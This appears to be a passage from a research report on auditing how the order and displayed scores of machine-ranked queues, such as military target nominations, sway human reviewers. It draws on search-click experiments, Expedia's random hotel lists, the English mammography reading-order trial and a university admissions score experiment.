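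Swapping rank 1 with rank k puts all the data into one comparison, which is useful when only that comparison matters. It doesn't measure the ranks in between, and each new value of k needs its own group of users, which can be large. In April 2016, Wikimedia Research tested a swap of only the second and third results on Wikimedia's own search pages, and the analysis used 295,129 search sessions.

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) describes FairPairs, the best-known method for swapping neighboring results. For each search, FairPairs uses a coin toss to pair the results either as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on. It then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two results. Every result stays within one place of its original rank.

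FairPairs was designed to measure relevance while controlling for position. For each pair of results, A and B, it shows A above B as often as B above A and counts clicks on the lower result. If A gets more clicks when it is lower than B gets when it is lower, A is probably more relevant. An auditor would use the same data to measure the effect of position, by comparing clicks on the same items in the upper and lower places.

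Radlinski and Joachims tested the method on 44,399 searches over about three months, using a search engine for arXiv, an archive of academic papers. They had no judges to compare the results, so they inserted the fiftieth-ranked result among the top eight and assumed it was usually worse than its new neighbor. In the lower place of a pair, it did get fewer clicks than a top-five result in the same place. But position strongly affected clicks even with this academic audience. People clicked the fifth result in only about 5 percent of searches, but they clicked the fiftieth-ranked result more often than that when it appeared first or second.

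The proof that FairPairs removes the effect of position needs two assumptions. First, users must respond to a result's relevance, not its identity, which could fail if they recognize a page they have already read. Second, a result's own relevance must affect its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. The arXiv data supported the second assumption. The cascade model predicts that users click a result more when the one above it is worse, but the arXiv users clicked it slightly less, presumably because a very poor result made some of them give up.

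Neighbor swaps change the queue very little, but they measure the effect of large moves poorly, which is a serious drawback when the queue is long. To compare rank 3 with rank 150, an analyst has to multiply 147 ratios. If each ratio has an independent error of 5 percent, the error in the product is roughly 60 percent. Neighbor swaps are also a poor way to detect dependence that sets in suddenly, such as at the bottom of the first screen, unless the analyst looks at that particular pair.

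### Expedia's random hotel lists

A person who clicks the wrong search result loses only a few seconds. Approving a strike should be a more considered decision, so position might matter less. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) has some evidence on this from hotel bookings. In an experiment, the travel site Expedia showed hotels to some customers in its usual order, with the most relevant at the top, and to others in random order.

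The data covered 166,036 searches over eight months, as Ursu (2016) describes in a thesis on the same experiment. Cleaning cut the number of hotel listings from 9.9 million to 4.5 million. Some listings had obvious errors, with prices as low as one cent and as high as $19 million a night, and Ursu discarded affected searches.

In the random lists, customers clicked more often on hotels in higher positions, so position affected which hotels they considered. But once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

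Under Expedia's own ranking, position seemed to affect both clicks and bookings. Customers who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it ranked highly, presumably because Expedia had put suitable hotels at the top. An analyst with only those records would have concluded that a high position persuades people to book.

Ursu also estimated the average effect of position in money, at $1.92. Earlier estimates made without random ordering were mostly higher, one as high as $35. The studies also differ in their models and customers, so confounding may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that the earlier estimates of position's effect still included a good deal of the effect of merit, even after controlling for recorded features.

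If target reviewers behaved like Expedia's customers, position would affect their approvals by determining which files they read properly. A fairly simple remedy, requiring reviewers to open every file, would then remove much of the effect. But it would be bold to infer this from hotel bookings, because the customers were spending their own money and had good reason to look closely before paying.

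The second step also has a subtler problem, because the random order made the hotels alike at every position but not the customers who clicked on them. Someone who scrolls to the thirtieth hotel and clicks may be unusually determined to book, which could raise the booking rate at the bottom of the list and hide a modest advantage at the top. Any audit that looks only at files reviewers chose to open would have the same problem.

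### When every item gets a yes or no

A missing click can mean that the user passed over a result or never looked at it. In the example above, of every 100 users shown result B in second place, 60 never looked at it, 28 looked and passed it over, and 12 clicked. The log records only 12 clicks and 88 blanks, so the 28 can't be told apart from the 60. Much of the theory of click models was developed to deal with this problem. *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023) distinguishes three ways in which clicks mislead: users can't click what the engine never displayed, they see lower results less often, and they click top results out of trust regardless of relevance.

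A target reviewer has to approve or reject each nomination, so rejections are visible. If the log separates them from nominations that expired or were still waiting when the shift ended, the auditor can compare approval rates directly, without first estimating who looked at which nominations.

The position-based model works poorly for approvals. It multiplies by a propensity for each position, which works for clicks because most click rates are low. If reviewers approve a nomination 90 percent of the time at the bottom of the queue, a top-to-bottom propensity ratio of 1.2 would imply a 108 percent approval rate at the top.

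Position also probably affects some nominations more than others. Suppose reviewers approve strong files 98 percent of the time at the top and 96 percent at the bottom, and borderline files 60 percent at the top and 30 percent at the bottom. The ratios are 1.02 and 2, so no single propensity describes both. If the queue has equal numbers of each, rank dependence is 16 percentage points, nearly all of it from the borderline files. The difference in approval rates is a better measure here than the ratio, and worth calculating separately for strong and borderline files if the records allow.

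Approvals compete with each other less than clicks do. A search user who finds a good page can stop, which is the idea behind the cascade model, but a reviewer who approves one nomination still has to decide on the next. Approvals would compete more if there were only enough aircraft for 30 strikes a day, because reviewers might then approve good nominations until they reached that limit and reject the rest.

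Finally, swapping search results changes more than swapping target files would. Google's results carry no visible score, so position is the only sign of how highly the engine rated them, and a result moved to the top gains whatever trust users have in the top result. A target file may keep its score and label when it moves, so a swap could miss most of the effect of trust, as with the hypothetical Reviewer C. Swapping the labels too would capture that effect, but giving reviewers a false label on a live target is much harder to justify than showing them a file a few minutes late.

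## English breast screening: reading the same cases in opposite orders

Breast screening centers in England have tried the milder change, giving experts the same files in a different order, on real patients' mammograms (breast X-rays), where a wrong decision could mean a missed cancer. Between December 2012 and November 2014, 46 centers took part for up to a year each. Software randomly assigned readers to go through a list of mammograms from first to last or from last to first. The images and the rules stayed the same.

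Two readers, who may be radiologists, specially trained radiographers or breast clinicians, examine each woman's mammograms. Each decides whether to *recall* her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Recall is the positive decision, so it corresponds to approval in a target queue. Readers must make this decision for every woman on the list, and typically take 36 seconds per woman.

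### The trial

The idea for the trial goes back to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Psychologists have since found this *vigilance decrement* in many laboratory tasks. In English breast screening, two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if both become less vigilant towards the end, both are at their worst for the same women. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), proposed reversing the order for one reader. The readers would then be at their best for different women, so they would disagree more often, more cases would go to a third opinion, and the centers should find more cancers.

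Each batch covered all the women screened on one machine in one day, usually a few dozen. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software chose one of four arrangements with equal probability: both readers forward, both backward, only the first backward, or only the second backward. Including the both-backward arrangement kept the readers blind to the comparison, because a reader with a reversed list couldn't tell whether the other reader had one too.

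Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported the results for 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For cancer detection, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 fewer to 4 more cancers per 10,000 women.

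Only 16 of the 46 centers had systems that hid the first reader's decision from the second. Seeing that decision can make the second reader more likely to agree with it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, which covers 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms, reports that second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did. But this influence probably doesn't explain the English result, because the 16 centers that hid the decision also had detection rates of 0.88 and 0.87 percent.

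Readers also departed from the assigned order for about 1 case in 13, whereas the team's protocol had allowed for about 1 in 500. The software detected these departures because it recorded the order of readers' decisions as well as the order of the list.

### Equal totals, different women

In the same trial, a single reader's recall rate fell from 6.4 percent for the first woman in a batch to 4.6 percent for the fortieth. This is consistent with the table, where reversing a list made no difference to recall, because reversal changes which women are read early or late but not how many.

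Suppose each reader flags 6 percent of the women in the half of the batch they read first and 4 percent in the half they read second, and the two readers never flag the same woman. If both read the list from the top, at least one reader flags 12 percent of the women in the first half of the list and 8 percent in the second. If they read in opposite directions, at least one reader flags 10 percent in each half. The overall flag rate and the disagreement rate are both 10 percent either way, but some of the flagged women are different.

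Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. Reading the cases in opposite orders did not produce more disagreements. It would have if the readers' extra early recalls had mostly been of the same women.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the trial's data, supports this. It looked at 401,682 women whose two readers worked without knowing each other's decisions. It found that when at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, both did in 47 percent of cases. The figure was 83 percent for women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of their next screening round, and 41 percent for the rest. Many recalls therefore involve women without cancer whose images readers disagree about, and a case's position in the reading order could affect these decisions most.

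An organization that reversed a target queue would have to check whether reviewers had approved the same targets, because order could change which targets they approved without changing the total.

### Two hundred cases without a break

Eight years after the trial report, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) published the analysis by position in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They used data from 1,069,566 of the women, excluding those whose first reader had not followed the assigned order or could not be identified. They counted only the first reader's decisions, which no one else's opinion could have influenced. Readers often open one batch straight after another, so the team joined batches into sessions and ended a session whenever a reader went 20 minutes without entering a decision.

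The figures below are estimates from the team's models, adjusted for each woman's age and whether she had attended screening before. They start with the second case because the team couldn't time the first.

| Case in the session | Recall rate | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.66% | 7.1 | 73.7 |
| 40th | 3.99% | 7.0 | 64.0 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 6.8 | 60.6 |
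| 200th | 3.24% | 6.4 | 55.1 |

The recall rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, or about 30 percent of its starting value. In a program that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates would be 28,400 recalls.

Cancer detection did not measurably change. The small fall in the table is not statistically significant, and it becomes a slight rise over the session under a 10-minute definition of a break. But the confidence interval is wide. When the odds ratio that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give for every five cases is compounded over the whole session, the interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3 percent. So the study is good evidence against a collapse in detection, but weaker evidence that position caused no missed cancers.

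### What the opposite orders rule out

The women at the top of the list may have had more suspicious mammograms, though there is no obvious reason why they would, since the centers compile their lists alphabetically by surname from family doctors' records. But the order of the Israeli parole hearings also seemed harmless until someone asked how it was set. Here, the reversed lists allow a proper test of this possibility.

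The recall rate fell over the batch for readers going in either direction, with more than 500,000 readings each way. If the mammograms near the top had been more suspicious, the rate would have tended to rise for readers going backward, because they reached those mammograms last.

The same comparison can separate the two influences when both are present. Let P be the drop in the recall rate from the start to the end of the list that comes from position, and W the drop that comes from differences between the women:

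forward drop = P + W

backward drop = P − W

Half the sum of the two drops is P, and half the difference is W. This assumes that the two influences add up and that the readers' directions are assigned at random, as they were in the trial. If one reader always read the cases backward, any difference in how the two readers respond to position would distort the result.

The method also works on a list sorted by merit. The first section's hypothetical target reviewer, who decides by position 40 percent of the time, approves 30 percentage points more of the top half than of the bottom half in the machine's order. Reversing the list puts the weaker nominations first, and the reviewer then approves 6 points less of the first half than of the second. P is therefore (30 − 6) / 2 = 12 points and W is 18, the same values a full shuffle would give.

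Reversing a list gives the most information about the cases at its two ends. In a batch of 35, the first and last women move 34 places and the eighteenth doesn't move. The English check also covers only the first 60 places in a batch, and only a little over half of the modeled fall in recall had happened by the 60th case of a session.

The evidence on later cases comes from ordinary records. Readers who choose long sessions might be stricter, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, and the decline remained. Readers might also put difficult cases aside for later, but adding those cases back made no difference. The recall rate also partly reset after a break, which an alphabetical list is unlikely to have caused. It started at 4.95 percent after at least eight hours away, compared with 4.66 percent when shorter breaks were also counted.

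### Stricter readers or worse ones

A falling recall rate could mean that readers were getting worse at spotting cancer, or that they were requiring stronger signs of it before recalling anyone. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for such decisions, treats these possibilities separately.

In this theory, each mammogram gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Women with cancer produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader sets a threshold and recalls everyone above it. A reader who loses accuracy finds it harder to tell the groups apart. A reader who raises the threshold can tell them apart as well as before, but recalls fewer women of both kinds. The usual measures are

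d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter threshold.

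Over a session, c rose and d′ showed no matching change. In the first session of the working day, specificity rose from 95.3 percent in the first 30 cases to 96.5 percent after the 90th. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers become more reluctant to recall and stop searching each image sooner, without becoming less able to recognize cancer. They acknowledge that there may be other explanations.

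They also say that accuracy improved. The share of correct decisions did rise, but about 99 in 100 of these women had no cancer, so a reader can raise that share just by recalling fewer of them.

A stricter threshold normally means that a reader misses more cancers. Suppose a reader starts the day with a sensitivity of 80 percent. If d′ stays the same while specificity rises from 95.3 to 96.5 percent, sensitivity falls to 76 percent. Among 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, the reader would raise 12 fewer false alarms and find 0.4 fewer cancers, or one fewer per 2,500 women. The trial needed more than a million women to have a good chance of detecting a slightly larger difference of one in 2,000.

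Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the true number of missed cancers may be lower, because English readers recall women with such slight signs that a stricter threshold excludes very few cancers. They may be right, but an effect of this size would be hard to detect even in their data.

The researchers could check whether readers were missing more cancers only because the women's later diagnoses were known. Biopsies showed which recalled women had cancer, and registry records added 2,046 cancers that came to light through symptoms within three years of screening. The decision log alone would show the same 30 percent fall in recalls whether readers were recalling fewer healthy women or missing more cancers.

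The consequences of a false alarm also affect whether dependence on position is harmless. In screening, a false alarm causes anxiety and uses up appointments, but further tests usually clear the woman. A wrongly approved target may not get another check. If target reviewers were more lenient at the start of a session, as these readers were, they could approve every valid target at every position and still do serious harm by wrongly approving more targets near the top of the list.

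### Studies without a reversed list

The trial grew out of a much smaller study of one English center's records. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people over four years. The recall rate was 2.3 percent higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. (It is unclear from the abstract whether this means percentage points.) Both readers usually went through each batch in the same direction, so the first cases might have differed from the later ones. There were also too few cancers to examine cancer detection.

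*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) used far more data, 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Between the 10th and the 200th case in a batch, false alarms fell from 5.4 to 3.9 percent of readings, and detected cancers from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000. The drop in detected cancers looks like the loss of detection that the English team did not find.

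But the Norwegian radiologists could sort their lists, and some seem to have read suspicious cases first. The first three cases in a batch had 7.2 detected cancers per 1,000 readings, nearly twice the rate after the 66th case. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader had sometimes pointed out suspicious cases to the next reader, who then started with them. They excluded the first three positions from their models, but this may not have fully solved the problem.

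The Norwegian records also had no data on cancers that emerged between screenings, so a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Cancers flagged by at least one radiologist fell from 4.6 to 4.3 per 1,000 readings between the 10th and 200th cases, which accounts for about three quarters of the fall in detection. Either fewer of the later women had cancer, or both radiologists missed more of the cancers that were there. The records can't show which happened.

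The decline could still be real. Norwegian radiologists flagged a cancer in about 4 of every 1,000 readings, roughly half the English trial's detection rate, and they read faster. A stricter threshold might lead them to miss more cancers. But the two countries are hard to compare, because women attend screening every two years in Norway and every three in England.

A US study gives some idea of how much an unplanned reading order can exaggerate the effect of a case's position. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, examined 121,652 three-dimensional mammograms. The raw false-alarm rate fell from 15.5 to 10.5 percent over the first three cases of a batch. After adjustment for the women's age and breast density, the time of day and other factors, it fell from 11.5 to 9.4 percent. The adjustment removed more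 than half of the apparent effect, and unrecorded factors could explain some of the rest.

### An alphabetical list and a ranked one

The English lists were not ranked by suspicion and had no machine scores, so the trial measures the effect of working through a list but not the effect of trusting a rank or label.

Software has chosen the order in at least one smaller experiment, though it didn't rank the cases by suspicion of cancer either. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read the same 150 examinations in random order, from the least to the most dense breasts, and with similar-looking examinations grouped by software. Compared with random order, ordering by density slightly improved the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases and cut the reading time per examination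 from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds. Grouping similar examinations didn't improve that ability and made reading slightly slower than in random order.

Such a ranking would put most of the cancers near the top and leave long runs of healthy women below. Backmann and colleagues point out that people who have just seen many negative cases come to expect another, and may miss a positive one. Reviewers could therefore become much stricter towards the bottom of a ranked target queue than the English readers did, so the 1.4-point fall is not a reliable estimate of how much stricter they would become.

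## University admissions: showing reviewers one of two equally good scores

In the 2021–22 season, admissions officers at a selective US university saw a machine score beside each application, from one of two models chosen at random. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,545 of these applications in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* The two models were about equally accurate but often disagreed, so the same applicant might appear as an 8 or as a 5. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

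### When a score is a good reason

As the first section noted, relying on a score isn't always a fault. An audit that treated every response to a score as a fault would penalize reviewers for using the system sensibly.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this definition mixes up different reasons for a bad result. Suppose a reviewer's own reading conflicts with the machine's on 100 nominations, the machine is right about 70 of them, and nothing shows which 70. If all mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer does best to follow the machine every time, yet the usual definition would count 30 cases of over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare the reviewer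 with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Under their definition, a reviewer over-relies on the machine by following it in such conflicts more often than the rational decision-maker would.

In targeting, some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, approval makes sense only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, so a machine that is right 70 percent of the time wouldn't justify approval.

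Effort complicates this further. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the machine's advice whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the machine and the human are right, λ is the effort of working out the answer, and γ + β is how much the person gains by being right instead of wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and a machine 85 percent. If the effort of reading the file is a tenth of what the reviewer has at stake, the threshold for following the machine falls to 80 percent, and the reviewer follows it even though it is less accurate. That may be rational for a tired reviewer, but the people near the target bear most of the harm from a mistake.

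It is therefore hard to say how much weight on a score is too much. The admissions experiment avoids this problem by looking only at differences between two defensible scores. Models of similar accuracy can disagree about individuals, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined eight datasets and found that between 4 and 53 percent of people got conflicting predictions from models whose performance was within 1 percent of each other. It counted a person if any competing model disagreed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be a far milder problem than such worst-case figures suggest, because many of the models make mostly the same predictions.

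*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that when two equally well-justified models make conflicting predictions, the predictions are equally justified too, which can give someone grounds to contest a decision. Suppose one such model scores a target 8 and the other scores it 5. An organization that approved the target at 8 but would have rejected it at 5 would struggle to defend the approval if it had no reason to prefer the first model.

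Reviewers see one score and don't know that another model disagreed, so if scores are informative, reviewers should be swayed a little by whichever one they see. The experiment measures how much the choice of model affects decisions. If the effect is large, the fault may lie with whoever decided to show only one score, rather than with the reviewers.

### Why the same pair of scores holds merit fixed

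Lee and colleagues built both models with the same inputs and method but trained them on somewhat different past admissions data. Each model sorted applicants into tenths, or *deciles*, by their predicted chance of admission, with 10 the highest. The two scores differed for 73.2 percent of applicants, and the average difference among those applicants was about two deciles.

Admission rates rose steadily with the score officers saw, but applicants' merit alone could explain that. The random choice of model allows a better comparison.

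Some applicants got an 8 from Model 1 and a 5 from Model 2. Both scores existed before review began, so the officers' opinions couldn't have affected them. A random draw then presented about half of these applicants as 8s and the rest as 5s. The draw took no account of merit, so the two groups should be about equally strong, even in essays and references that the models didn't use. If officers admitted 7 percent of those shown as 8s and 5 percent of those shown as 5s, the 2-percentage-point gap would come from the displayed score or from chance. In the equation from the first section, the expression in curly brackets is zero on average.

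The analyst can repeat this for every pair of scores that differ and average the results. With H for an applicant's higher score, L for the lower one, and Y for admission, Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic reliance* as

E[Y(H) − Y(L)], for applicants whose two scores differ

This has the same form as rank dependence, with displayed scores in place of ranks. A later version of the paper renames it *algorithmic sensitivity*, which is a better term because it doesn't imply that the officers were right or wrong to respond.

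The team divided the 14,305 applicants with differing scores by which model had given the higher one, then compared applicants whose higher score reviewers saw with those whose lower score they saw. This meant they did not need a separate estimate for each pair.

| Model giving the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
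|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
| Model 2 | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
| Both groups combined | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.4 (−0.2 to +1.1) |

The other 5,240 applicants had the same score from both models, so the draw changed nothing that officers saw. As expected, their admission rates did not differ detectably between the two arms.

### How small is small?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But officers admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, so an increase of one point would mean a quarter more admissions. The data are consistent both with no effect and with a score that matters a good deal to the few applicants who have a real chance.

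The team checked this on 3,561 applicants whose scores differed and who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Officers admitted about 9 percent of them. The average effect was about half a point, but the published standard errors imply an interval from roughly −1.4 to +2.4 points, so the check does not rule out another increase of about a quarter.

No demographic group showed a statistically significant effect. The largest estimate, for applicants from underrepresented minorities, was 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +4.0. The estimate was almost exactly zero for women and 0.6 points for men.

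An average near zero could also result from officers reacting in opposite ways. One officer might favor high scorers, while another reads low scorers' applications with extra care in case a good applicant was scored too low. Lee and colleagues don't report results for individual officers, and an audit of target reviewers would need them.

If officers were relying on the score, the effect should generally grow with the gap between the two scores. The published breakdown by gap has a sign error for applicants whose higher score came from Model 1, because it reverses the subtraction in the paper's definition. At a gap of three deciles, a rise of 3.7 points therefore appears as a fall. The table below uses the published admission rates, corrects the sign, and combines the two groups.

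| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 (0.0 to +2.5) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 (+1.0 to +3.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 (−1.7 to +2.5) |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.4) |
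| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 (−2.9 to +5.3) |

The pattern is still erratic, and the bottom rows are based on very few admissions. At a gap of five deciles, officers admitted about 1 of 230 applicants shown with the higher score and 11 of 232 shown with the lower one. There is no obvious reason a much higher score would hurt an applicant, so this difference is probably due to chance.

But the corrected figures support the paper's conclusion less well. Combining all the gaps from two to six deciles gives an effect of 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.9, on a base of about 3 percent. Nobody planned that calculation in advance, and choosing where to divide the data after seeing the results makes a false finding more likely. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the experiment and to avoid citing it as proof that experts ignore arbitrary differences in scores.

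### What the officers did with the score

The university presented the score as a rough signal to help officers decide where to focus. It wasn't a recommendation to admit, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. A label such as "high priority" on a target is closer to a recommendation, so its effect could well be larger.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the score or used it with discretion. They estimate the effect of putting a particular score on the screen, whether or not anyone looked at it. If officers barely noticed the scores, the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when reviewers pay attention to them.

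Officers could also use the score to read high-scoring applications first, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023), an earlier paper on the admissions tool, says that staff used to sort applications into three pools by test score and start with the top pool, though people read every application. If officers used the tool's score in the same way, a higher score also led to an earlier reading, and the 0.4 points include any effect of being read earlier. If they didn't, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of reading order from the experiment.

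The 2023 paper also describes a review that lasted about a month for early applicants and three months for the rest, with outside readers helping on the first pass. Staff went through the applications repeatedly until they had filled the class. They could later overrule an early reader who had been swayed by a score, and the experiment measured only the final decision. A target nomination, by contrast, may be reviewed only once.

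The evidence is mixed on whether this result would hold under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The experts relied more on the advice when they had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The paper also cites earlier work in which people relied on automation less under time pressure.

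The order in which people see things may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) discusses two experiments with people under time pressure. In one, they tended to stay with a recommendation shown at the start. In the other, the recommendation came after they had made a first decision, and they tended to keep that decision. If hurried people stick with whatever came first, a ranked target queue favors the machine's judgment, because reviewers see its score before opening the file.

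Higher stakes don't necessarily protect against this. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes tended to defer more to incorrect advice, though the difference was only a trend.

Two experiments come closer to targeting, with different results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people tell enemies from civilians in a simulation. Participants often reversed their choices when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random and so gave them no information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found them less prone to over-rely on an algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. That is mildly encouraging for the military, but the cadets were answering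 a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and the comparison with the public doesn't show that they judged independently of the machine.

The admissions officers had time, expertise, a detailed file on each applicant and a modest-looking score. Any of these could explain the small effect, and the experiment varied none of them. An auditor could use the same method on the queue being audited but shouldn't assume that the estimate holds there.

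### Two rankings of one target queue

The organization would first need two ranking models that had passed the same validation on past nominations. Similar average accuracy isn't enough, because one model might make more of its mistakes near hospitals. The admissions team met this standard only approximately. Model 2 did slightly better on validation data, but the team thought its older training data might make it less reliable in the coming season.

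Both models would rank each batch before review, and both ranks would be logged. A random draw would determine which model's order and scores the reviewer saw. The files and rules would be the same either way, and the reviewer would have to decide on every nomination.

Suppose that, over many batches, Model 1 ranks 400 nominations in the top half and Model 2 ranks the same 400 in the bottom half. The draw puts 200 of them in the top half of the screen, where reviewers approve 170 (85 percent), and 200 in the bottom half, where reviewers approve 150 (75 percent). Rank dependence is therefore 10 percentage points. Broad bands such as halves are enough for this comparison, and matching on exact ranks would be impractical because a queue of 200 has 40,000 possible pairs of ranks.

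In admissions, the score shown to reviewers could be drawn at random for each applicant. In this audit, the draw has to be made once per batch, because an order applies to a whole list. Nominations in the same batch share a draw, and usually a reviewer and a day, so they are not independent observations and the audit would need more of them.

This design would detect Reviewer C from the first section, who follows the scores. It would not distinguish C from a reviewer who follows list position, because the score and the position change together. The organization could tell these two kinds of reviewer apart by hiding the scores in some batches, and in others listing nominations by arrival time and varying only the score.

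Reviewers' behavior also changes as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for this. If a trial shows advice on half of a reviewer's cases, habits learned from that half can carry over to the rest and bias the comparison. Showing one of two rankings should reduce this bias, since the reviewer sees a ranking in every case. But a reviewer who has watched the rankings do well for six months may follow them more closely than in the first week, so the results of a single early test could soon be out of date.

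The design also can't measure the effect of a score when both models give the same one. In the admissions data, this was the case for about 44 percent of admitted applicants, so the experiment couldn't show whether the score had helped them. Similarly, two target models trained on the same intelligence could both rank the same mistaken nomination first, and comparing them wouldn't show how that ranking affected reviewers.

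One ethical argument for choosing between models at random applies poorly to targeting. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that when more people deserve a job or a medical treatment than can have it, a weighted lottery respects each person's claim. Nobody has a claim to be a target, so the case for randomizing a target queue has to rest on the organization having no good reason to prefer either ranking, and on what it could learn by randomizing.

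Even then, an organization that runs two models knows when they disagree, and this design hides the disagreement from the reviewer. For medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) favors combining several models and having the system sometimes abstain from predicting. A military could record the first reviewer's decision under the random order for the audit. If the models were far apart on a nomination, a second reviewer would then see both ranks before any strike, which would give the people at risk some protection. But a first reviewer who knows that someone else will check may read less carefully, which could increase the dependence the audit is trying to measure.

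## Child-abuse hotline and immigration detention: when the software changed its advice

The admissions officers saw different scores because of a random draw. A machine's advice can also change because the software has a fault or its owner rewrites the rules, which may have nothing to do with the person under review. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because it changes what reviewers see without anyone having planned a study. It has happened at two US agencies. Reviewers at a child-abuse hotline seem to have resisted much of the bad advice, while immigration officers mostly followed the advice they were given.

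### A hotline with wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers either *screen in* a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the report gets a "mandatory screen-in" flag, although a worker can screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

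Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some scores were wrong. The software looked up each family's history in county databases, and some lookups had returned zeros regardless of what the records contained. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the county's records and compared them with the ones workers had seen up to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

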